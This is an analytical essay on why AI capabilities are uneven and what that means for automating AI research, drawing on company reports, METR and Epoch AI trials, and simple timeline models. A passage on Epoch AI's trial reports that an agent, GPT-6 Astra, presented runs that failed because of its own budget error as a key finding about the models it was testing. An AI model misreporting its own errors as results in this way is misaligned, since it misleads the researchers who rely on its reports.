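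Experiments on larger models offer suggestive evidence. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models on the 8 puzzle, a three-by-three sliding-tile puzzle, without letting them run code. The models lost track of the board and planned badly. They were weak at the puzzle in general, so the experiment doesn't reproduce Bhatia's odd result of success on hard boards and failure on easy ones. Mitchell describes a closer parallel in The Yale Review, a 2025 experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple maths problems, such as some of the kiwis in a basket being smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse.

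*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* argues that training could fix any one failure of this kind, but that the need for such training shows how poorly models apply what they know to new tasks. Similarly, The Yale Review quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar puzzle games is evidence against the strongest form of that view, unless OpenAI trained it on very similar games.

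Large models have some internal measure of difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. On competition maths problems, the best probe's difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with how hard people find the problems. On a set ranked by how hard the problems are for other models, the best correlation was 0.58. The two sets contained different problems, which may explain some of the gap. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the signal, as Tsiokos warns too.

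### Reasoning training favours checkable tasks

The most popular explanation for jaggedness is that companies can train models hardest on work that a program can score. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives this explanation and compares the training to practice. The model must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. Raschka (2025) notes that mathematics and code are the typical cases, but the method can extend to other fields.

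The best evidence is the order in which skills improved. Mathematics and programming improved quickly while scores on tax questions hardly changed, and METR found models much weaker at designing evaluations than at tasks a program can mark. The training may also worsen some abilities that it doesn't score. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张's Chinese article about the debate, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman said that models trained this way keep reusing the same themes and character names in fiction.

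Checkability alone doesn't explain the unevenness, because models are still bad at some tasks that are trivial to check. August (2026) found in July that leading models were terrible at jigsaw puzzles, though a program can check a jigsaw instantly. Models are also bad at reading clocks and counting objects, which are also easy to check. For a model to improve at a checkable task, a company has to build practice tasks, and the model has to succeed often enough at first to learn from them. This weaker version of the explanation is about how quickly a gap can close once someone works on it.

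People disagree about whether AI research is checkable. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that most of it is, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they can measure both. Toby Ord objects that AI has begun to automate proofs but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that finding new concepts matters less in AI research than in mathematics.

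In the September debate, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguished research that optimises a known target from research that changes the target. Alec Radford changed the target when he chose to train a network to predict the next word of ordinary text while DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. No existing score would have singled out that choice. Other ideas can be measured but help only in a very large training run, which makes them too expensive to try thousands of times. Patel is probably right about the many small improvements that make up most AI research, but less clearly right about the few decisions that set its direction.

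### Practice differs from the real job

A sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulation a system trains in and the world it has to work in. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) borrows the idea from robotics. The company Figure used only simulation to train a robot to walk, and the real robot then walked without adjustment. Floors are easy to simulate because they are static. A hammer is harder because a small error in the simulated friction can lead the robot to learn a grip that fails in reality.

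Lee argues that office work has the same problem. Go, programming and Lean proofs follow exact rules, so practising them is almost the same as doing them. Most other professions involve dealing with people, and nobody can simulate people well. This problem is separate from the difficulty of checking whether a task was done correctly. A program can easily check whether a simulated nail has gone in, but success in the simulation may not carry over to a real nail.

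The hammering example is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a 2017 video of a simulated hand, in which pure trial and error produced an awkward grip and a method that added human demonstrations produced a better one. The video shows strange behaviour in simulation but doesn't show how well the skill transfers to a real robot. Lee relies mostly on analogy for office work. AI has changed programming more than law or architecture, but the other proposed causes could explain that too.

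The main objection is that simulations can improve. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* proposes building them from real-world data, training robots in them and returning the results to real machines, though this is more a plan than a result. Lee names folding a T-shirt as a task that nobody can yet replicate well enough in training. However, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. That prediction should let us test fairly soon how long such gaps last. Companies also have slower alternatives to simulation, such as paying people to demonstrate a task or letting an imperfect system learn by doing it.

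Much of AI research needs no simulation, because an experiment on a small model is a real experiment. The remaining gap is between small and large experiments, since a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Research also involves persuading colleagues and sharing scarce computing time, and Lee's argument applies to these tasks as it does in any other office.

### Perception is weaker than language

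Pictures account for most of the leading models' errors on easy questions. *The Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed* quotes an early observation by Lee that OpenAI's o1 could sometimes solve a problem described in words but fail when the same problem was shown as a diagram or photograph. Both versions require the same reasoning, so this is good evidence that perception was the weak part.

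But weak perception can't explain failures that involve only symbols and text, such as those in Bhatia's model and the kiwi problem. This explanation also leaves open why perception is weak. Neglect by researchers is an unlikely reason. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,934 conference papers on language models by the abilities they covered. Perception appeared in 12.3% of them, making it the fourth most studied of 14 areas.

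These weaknesses can shrink quickly, as the rise in ClockBench scores shows. They probably matter less in AI research than in most work, because a model can often read the numbers behind a chart instead of looking at the chart.

### Some work leaves few records

Models learn most easily what people have written down. Bhatia's experiment is the cleanest evidence for this, since Bhatia knew exactly what was in the training data. A less certain example comes from a large model, GPT-4. According to notes on a 2026 talk by Karpathy, it played chess much better than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. The improvement had appeared to come from the model's larger size.

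Toner gives an example of knowledge that hardly anyone writes down. Her husband, a chemist, had an adviser with decades of laboratory experience who could have helped over a video call. The adviser would have drawn on years of building parts that didn't quite work and finding out why. Toner doubts that an AI system without such experience could give such advice well.

The chess story also weakens the case for a lasting gap, because the gap closed as soon as someone added the data. Models can sometimes learn without any records, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. Missing records should therefore cause a lasting gap only where practice is also difficult, as it is in the chemist's laboratory. AI companies are better placed than the chemist because they have the code and results of their own experiments, though researchers' reasons for dropping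 an idea are probably much less well documented.

### Models don't learn on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't pick up a company's habits and get better at the work as a new employee does. It starts a task with only its training and whatever information people have given it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that this limitation makes models less productive and rejects the idea that they can already automate all office work. In One Useful Thing, Mollick cites an attempt to map AI abilities in 2025 that found very little improvement in memory.

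The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but O'Neill said in the September debate that after hundreds of small updates, common training methods make a model lose general abilities it had learned earlier. Reinforcement learning does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. Some of Tsiokos's networks showed the same problem on a small scale, losing an exact skill after one update.

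In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, however, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton calls such forgetting "totally curable" with a method he and Javed have worked on. The two have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a commercial interest in the claim. They also think the world is too complex for any simulator to capture, which would make learning on the job necessary.

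Companies can also work around the problem by letting a model save notes or keep its earlier reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did on the puzzle games. Frequent retraining helps too. O'Neill described how the software company Cursor checks its coding model every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved.

Models sometimes lack context only because they lack access to it. GPT-4.1 couldn't email medical study authors, but someone could give it an email account in an afternoon. Learning which authors reply and whose data to trust would take much longer.

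Other gaps reflect risk more than ability. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI agents work better where mistakes do little harm, which is why a tool that writes research reports is more useful than one that shops online. Toner adds that in some settings people try to make the AI fail. Neither problem should slow AI research much, because most failed experiments do no harm beyond their cost and a research team wants its AI to succeed.

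### How long each cause is likely to last

Nobody has measured how fast these causes disappear, so the speeds below are judgements based on the cases already described.

| Cause | What would remove it | Likely speed | Would more AI research labour help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor interface or missing access | Better tools, settings and permissions | Weeks to months | Yes, though people must grant the access |
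| No automatic score | Reliable ways to grade judgement | Months if a checker is possible, years if results arrive late | Yes for building checkers, little for waiting |
| Practice unlike the real job | Better simulations, or training on real work | Fast for software, slow for people and physical objects | Partly, because real trials still take time |
| Weak perception | More visual practice and tools for looking again | Perhaps one to three years for many tasks | Yes, because most practice is cheap to score |
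| Few records | Recording the work, or practice that replaces records | Months if data exist, years if experts must produce them | Little where only people have the knowledge |
| No learning on the job | Updating a model without damaging it | Unknown, possibly sudden | Yes, unless it needs an idea that AI can't find |

Several causes can affect the same task. For example, the quality of an AI evaluation's design is hard to score, and designing one well draws on experience that researchers rarely write down. If a company solved only one of those problems, models might still do the task badly. But a single advance could also ease both problems, since a model that learned well on the job would need records and simulations less.

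More AI labour would help most where experiments run on computers and produce results quickly, and least where someone has to wait for events to unfold. For example, it may take years to learn whether a business strategy works, however many copies of a model are available to study it.

Of the proposed causes, models' weakness at learning on the job is the one whose duration is hardest to predict. O'Neill thinks further progress may need a fundamentally new method, which current AI may be unable to invent. In that case, extra AI labour would achieve little until people found the method themselves. If Sutton is right that the method largely exists already, the biggest difference between a model and an employee could disappear within a few model generations.

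## Records of AI at work in research laboratories and other expert jobs

If AI improves fastest at tasks a program can score, agents in an AI laboratory should do best at research tasks with quick, clear outcomes. AI companies have begun to publish records that allow a rough check of this. The most detailed are in two OpenAI reports from 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November). Both describe how the company's researchers use coding agents such as Codex.

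### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates that from 1 August to 18 October 2026 agents completed 79% of the training-run monitoring tasks that researchers gave them, with no human help. Monitoring means watching a model while it trains, catching problems and getting the run back on course. The estimate is 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested, and 25% for inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

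The 25% for serving code is hard to explain if agents simply do better on tasks that are easy to check, because engineers can measure whether this code works and how fast it runs. Perhaps agents struggle because the code has to fit a large private system and specialised hardware, so a change can pass its own tests and still break something else. Monitoring may be easier because many problems have familiar signs, such as a crash or a sudden jump in the model's error.

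EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the change over time for tasks of two lengths:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gap between the two rows stayed at 10 or 11 points. On METR's logistic curve, though, task length mattered less by October. Doubling it doubled the odds of failure in March and multiplied them by about 1.6 in October. A curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are rough because they rest on two figures per month, but they are much shorter than the working week that METR's tasks suggest for GPT-6 Astra. Naam found a similarly large gap between benchmarks and real work.

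In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the announcement describes the most the AI can do with a person steering it, while the 35% counts only work that agents finished alone. According to OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months.

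### How OpenAI sorted and scored the tasks

The September report sorts agents' work with a list of tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that economists use to study automation, and it breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's list has more than 60 narrower tasks in six phases:

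- deciding what to work on and where to put resources
- designing research ideas and engineering plans
- building code and datasets
- running training, tests, hardware and public services
- analysing experiments and models
- communicating findings and decisions

Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, so its list can show unevenness that broader categories would hide. The list is a first attempt, based on earlier literature and brainstorming, and it describes how people do research now. AI systems might skip some of these tasks. For instance, they may not need to write memos summarising results if they can share information in another way.

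OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether tasks succeeded. For the September report, this agent classified the outcomes of researchers' tasks when it could determine them, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have taken, since nobody timed a person doing the same tasks by hand. OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October, so those figures shouldn't be combined with the September charts.

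Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably biases the results towards work that is easy to check. When an agent repairs a broken program, there is usually a record of the program running again, but when it recommends a research direction, the outcome may be unclear for months. The published rates are therefore least informative about the tasks that people expect to be automated last.

OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Some of their work is very different from devising a new training method.

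### Better agents or better assignments

Researchers choose what to give the agents, and EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that those choices may have changed. Such a change could raise the success rate considerably even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose agents consistently finish 60% of easy assignments and 15% of hard ones. If the share of easy assignments rises from 20% to 70%, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 46.5%. These numbers are invented, but the increase is almost as large as the one on two-to-four-hour tasks.

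The mix of tasks did change. The September report says that technical help and monitoring runs, the category with the 79% success rate, grew notably. Use has also grown steeply. At list prices, the median researcher's agents used a little over $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. More expensive models account for part of that increase, but researchers who delegate so much more work are probably delegating a different mix of it.

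The table could also understate the improvement. OpenAI's researchers have been delegating higher-level and longer tasks as the agents improved, and they may also have chosen more ambitious tasks within each length band.

Some of the improvement is surely real. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. This evidence doesn't depend on an AI judge or on estimated task lengths. But it covers only troubleshooting, and it doesn't show how much of the doubling came from better agents.

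The gap between categories may partly reflect task length, since monitoring a run may be a shorter job than writing serving code. At the rates in the table, length alone would explain the gap between 79% and 25% only if the serving tasks were typically 10 to 40 times as long. A difference that large is possible if some monitoring tasks take a person ten minutes and some serving tasks take most of a day. A table of success by both category and length would show how much of the gap is due to length.

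The most direct evidence on AI research shows that success is uneven, but not whether the weak categories are catching up. That would require success rates for each category at two dates, and OpenAI appears to have published them only for a single 11-week period. The overall rate could have doubled because agents improved at everything, or because they went from good to excellent at monitoring while hardly improving at serving code.

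### Who has the ideas

In the September data, high-level planning makes up a very small share of the text that agents produce. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because choosing a project takes far fewer words than programming it. OpenAI says more clearly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system or release it.

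For the November report, OpenAI also interviewed ten researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

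If that account is right, agents began contributing to one of the parts of the job thought safest from automation within a single model generation. But "helped to generate" could mean that an agent proposed the idea or that it ran the analysis in which a person noticed something. A few ideas recalled by ten people at one company are too few to establish how often either happens. The interviews are most useful as a counterexample to the view that AI contributes nothing to research ideas, but they aren't evidence that it can supply them alone.

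In a larger survey, 101 people at OpenAI said what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Nobody had to make the trade, and people are poor at judging hypothetical losses. Still, the respondents also complain about the agents' judgement, so they evidently value the agents despite large weaknesses, provided that someone else makes up for them.

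### A measure from Anthropic and an outside assessment

Anthropic instead measures how much of each task Claude takes on. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves the result.

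By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in its finest tier. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

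The jump from under 1% to 26% exaggerates how sudden the change was, because the measure counts only work that crosses a threshold. AI can get better at a task for months within level 3 without adding to the total. The zero at level 5 matters as much as the 26% for judging how long the last tasks will take to automate. It means that in August, people at Anthropic still had a part in every kind of research work the company measured, if only to approve the result.

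None of these figures measures whether research goes faster. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining that question, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

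This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. More importantly for jaggedness, the estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks. A company could double its speed on those tasks without getting any faster at improving models' research judgement, and the index would barely show the difference.

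### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tested that kind of judgement more directly, by giving models the work its own staff do and grading the results by hand. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho tried three tasks for *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The models had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write an article from survey data, and move a finished article from Google Docs to two publishing systems, and they failed all three tasks. Claude's article at first left out some of the survey questions, and it was still full of small errors after about forty comments. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article successfully but then made up the footnotes.

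Ho thought a person would find the article easier than the website, but expected AI to succeed at the website first. Ho forecast a 50% chance of success by late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for publishing, and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) turned this into a regular test with five categories of work. A score of 100% means that a model's output meets everything Epoch AI would expect of an employee. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because someone has to find and fix the remaining problems. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

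In the next round, in November, none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combination of many benchmarks. Unlike most benchmark questions, much of Epoch AI's work has no clear answer. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model scored about 17 points higher than its predecessor, while OpenAI's did not improve.

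In research, models failed mainly by choosing badly. They recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. In October they could suggest promising directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

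The wrong budget was a slip any researcher might make. Treating the result as a discovery was worse, because a large part of experimental work is noticing when a surprising number has a boring explanation. An agent that makes this mistake early in a long project could spend the rest of it studying its own error.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias makes it harder for them to improve a draft by reviewing it, and it is a reason for caution about the company figures, since OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on AI judges. The bias may be smaller when the judge only has to check whether a program ran than when it compares two pieces of writing.

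Epoch AI's trial has fewer tasks than the company records, and they come from one organisation with its own house style. The models may have lost some points more for missing that style than for poor quality. When staff asked for a graphic and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, while Epoch AI's designer made a simple one. Most readers would probably prefer the designer's version, but another employer might be less strict. However, the graders do this work themselves and would have to use the results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not of an employee, at analysing a data centre.

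Epoch AI has also built InnovationEval, a test of AI's ability to do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that it cannot yet do so.

### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and gave it a series of ambitious jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that the model is "almost" artificial general intelligence, defined here as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. Mollick calls this "jagged AGI" because the model still falls well behind people at parts of many tasks.

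One job was to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. Mollick could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on its first try.

Another was to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. The trial tested only the planning, because he stopped it before the business opened, partly out of worry that it would charge customers for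 a poor product.

The third job best shows the remaining gaps. Fable had to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and make it enjoyable. It built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, with notes from Auden's own criticism. Mollick found no major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game in which visitors rang bells. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems confidently without using what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

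Mollick concludes that the gaps in AI's abilities now lie more in taste and judgement than in simple errors and invented facts. Epoch AI's results suggest the same. In February, the models it tested were dropping survey questions and making up footnotes. By autumn, most of the reported problems were in choosing ideas, interpreting results and deciding what to leave out. The tasks had also changed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but two independent testers describing similar weaknesses is better evidence than either alone.

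Case reports like these are evidence of the best a model can do, and they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. But Mollick picked the jobs, ran most of them once and was the main judge, so we can't tell from the trials how often Fable would succeed or whether a typical user would get the same results. Other AI models also did some of the error checking on the Auden site, and they may miss the same errors Fable does.

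Failures of taste are especially hard to interpret. Mollick wonders whether the dull course website came from a weakness in Fable, a difference in preference or a vague request. Sending the same request to several professional course designers would provide a useful comparison. If half of them also produced fifteen weeks of tests, the problem would be the request. The problem with the poems is easier to attribute to the model, since Fable had already gathered material that included Auden's views.

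The last job was original research on entrepreneurship. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), calls the result interesting and useful. One good paper in a field with plentiful data is encouraging, but choosing a question that can be answered from existing data is easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on for a year.

### Other expert work

Which model looks best depends heavily on which fields the testers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and AI research. The team chose these fields because they expect AI to be most valuable there. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, even though it did badly at software engineering and trails Fable 5.2 in Epoch AI's trial. Its predecessor was also behind in software engineering on Lee's figures.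 The two tests differ, but the weakness seems to have persisted in the new release.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects across a wider range of paid work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had the top score. In the same July update, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

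Scores like these can make progress look slow and then sudden, because a model gets no credit for a project whether it meets 65% or 90% of the client's requirements. Once it meets them all, the client can hand over the work. Epoch AI's staff already partly automate one small part of their own work, a basic charting task. Epoch dropped that task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

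## From an uneven profile to the dates of the last automated tasks

In August 2026, people at Anthropic still had a part in every kind of research work the company measured. We can't work out from this alone how much their part slows the research or when it will end. The slowdown depends on how large the human share is, and the end date depends on how fast AI improves at the tasks people still do.

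### How much a small human share slows the work

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / a)

Here s is the share of the original work that people still do, and a is how many times faster AI does the rest. If people keep 5 hours of a 100-hour job (s = 5%) and AI does the other 95 hours of work ten times faster (a = 10), the job takes 14.5 hours, a speedup of about 6.9 times. The speedup can't exceed 20 times, however large a is, because the human work still takes 5 hours.

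| Share left to people | Speedup if a = 10 | Speedup if a = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | None |

As AI gets faster, the last few per cent of work that people still do takes up a larger share of the remaining time. In the 100-hour example, that share is about a third when a is 10 and 84% when a is 100. A laboratory could therefore find that people caused nearly all its delays even though AI had taken over 95% of the work they used to do.

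A bottleneck can take up most of a job's time and still leave a large speedup. GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce the twelve Cochrane reviews, which represented about twelve work-years, or roughly 3,000 working days. If the leftover tasks, such as writing to authors for unpublished data, took a person 1% of the original effort, the job would need 32 days, 30 of them for human work. It would still be about 94 times faster than before.

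Amdahl's law assumes that the human share is fixed and that nobody can make up for it by doing more of something else. Economists often use a more flexible formula. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses one in which the scarce input is computing power instead of human labour:

pace of progress = [w·C^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. The weight w reflects how much computing power matters, and ρ reflects how easily one input can replace the other. With ρ at −0.2, even unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about 30 times, which implies that w is about one half. Amdahl's law is the same formula with ρ at −1, where the same weight gives a limit of 2. The limit therefore depends heavily on how far researchers can reorganise their work around whatever is scarce.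 Epoch AI also makes this point in a passage that Forethought quotes.

### From a gap to a date

Both formulas describe the pace of work while people still do part of it. To estimate when AI will take over a particular task, we need its current time horizon, h, the horizon the task requires, H, and the doubling time, d:

time needed = d × log₂(H / h)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two domains' horizons. If one domain's horizon is 50 times longer than another's and both horizons double every four months, the weaker domain is 5.6 doublings behind, so its catch-up lag is about 23 months.

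The next table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. The horizons of 100 minutes and two minutes, and the doubling times of four and 20 months, are close to what METR found in 2025 for programming, computer use and self-driving. The other values are invented for comparison, and none of the results is a forecast.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 160 hours |
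|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 4 months | 2.2 years |
| 2 minutes | 4 months | 4.1 years |
| 12 seconds | 4 months | 5.2 years |
| 2 minutes | 8 months | 8.2 years |
| 2 minutes | 20 months | 20.4 years |

Making the starting gap ten times larger adds about 13 months, while making the doubling time five times longer adds 16 years. Differences in growth rate therefore matter much more than the starting gap, and a test that compares domains on a single date measures only the gap.

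METR drew a similar conclusion from its nine benchmarks, suggesting that within five years AI might reach horizons of days to weeks even in domains where, at the time, it could replace people for only seconds or minutes. This assumes that horizons in those domains keep doubling quickly, which we can check for computer use. In March 2025 the computer-use horizon was a minute or two, and the median OSWorld task takes people about two minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months, METR's usual curve gives a success rate of about 88% to 93% on a two-minute task by August 2026. If it doubled every 20 months, the curve gives 48% to 62%. The leading agents actually scored 86% to 90% on a corrected version of OSWorld. This check is crude, because the tasks vary in length and the slope of the curve is an assumption, but it clearly favours the faster rate.

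The formula also needs a value for H, and nobody knows the right one for a whole job. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to predict the automation of programming from METR's horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. The choice of H matters less if progress is fast. Requiring a horizon of a working year instead of a working month delays the predicted date by about 15 months if horizons double every four months, but by six years if they double every 20 months.

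Lifland and colleagues add that people disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months. The horizon then grows from two minutes to 160 hours in 2.4 years instead of 4.1, and passes every finite length within 40 months. A 10% difference per doubling is too small to detect reliably in a few noisy measurements. For these reasons the group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, although that measure has its own problems when it relies on the programmers' reports.

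### How the number of tasks matters

A job ends up fully automated only when the slowest of its tasks does. Suppose AI could start doing each remaining task at any time, with an average wait of one year, and progress on one task says nothing about progress on another. Suppose also that the chance of success in the next month is the same however long people have already waited. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time. With n tasks left, the first falls after 1/n of a year on average, the next after 1/(n − 1), and so on. The average time until the last one falls is

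1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n years.

That comes to 3.6 years for 20 tasks and 5.2 years for 100. Of the 100 tasks, half fall within about eight months and 95 within 2.9 years, and the last five take another 2.3 years. All the tasks in this example are equally hard, so a long tail can arise from chance alone. If a few tasks are automated late, that is therefore weak evidence that they are unusually difficult.

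Epoch AI's list of AI research work has more than 60 tasks. If tasks are automated independently, the average wait for the last of 60 is 4.7 years. Splitting every task on the list in two would raise this estimate without changing the actual work. The two halves of a task would usually be automated together, which is a reason to doubt the assumption of independence.

Tasks that depend on the same missing ability are automated at the same time. If 100 tasks depend on five abilities, each with an average wait of one year, the last task is automated after 2.3 years on average instead of 5.2. If all the tasks depend on one ability, the average is one year. If half of each task's wait comes from a cause common to all 100 and half from a cause of its own, the average is 3.1 years.

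When the same cause holds up all the remaining tasks, a very long tail is less likely, but the tasks can all be late together. With 20 independent tasks, there is a 64% chance that at least one remains to be automated after three years. If all 20 depend on one ability, that chance is 5%, but there is a 37% chance that none has been automated after a year, and observers might conclude that progress had stopped.

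These averages also assume that no task is much slower than the rest. If one of the 20 independent tasks has an average wait of ten years and the others still average one, the last task is automated after about 10.6 years on average. That one slow task adds more delay than another 80 ordinary tasks would. But exponential waits vary a lot, and real ones may vary less. If the waits followed a bell curve with a mean of one year and a standard deviation of three months, the last of 100 independent tasks would be automated after only about 1.6 years on average.

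We can't use the calculation to predict how long the tail in AI research will be, because nobody has measured these waits. But it does show why it helps to look at how many separate causes the failures have and whether anyone knows how to fix them. A hundred failures that share five causes would be much less of an obstacle than a hundred with separate causes, and less of an obstacle than a single failure that nobody knows how to fix.

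### Unevenness above the required level

The most direct objection to a long tail is that unevenness stops mattering once AI's weakest relevant skill is good enough. Coey and Pueyo both argue along these lines. AI will always be worse at some things than at others, but that doesn't answer the objection, since it could still be good enough at all of them.

A better reply is that the required level can change. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a reason to expect this in AI research. Models learned today's methods partly from the enormous number of tutorials, forum answers and programs that people have written. If AI invents a technique as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, no such material will exist for it. A model that matched human researchers on the old techniques might do worse than them on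 the ones it invented.

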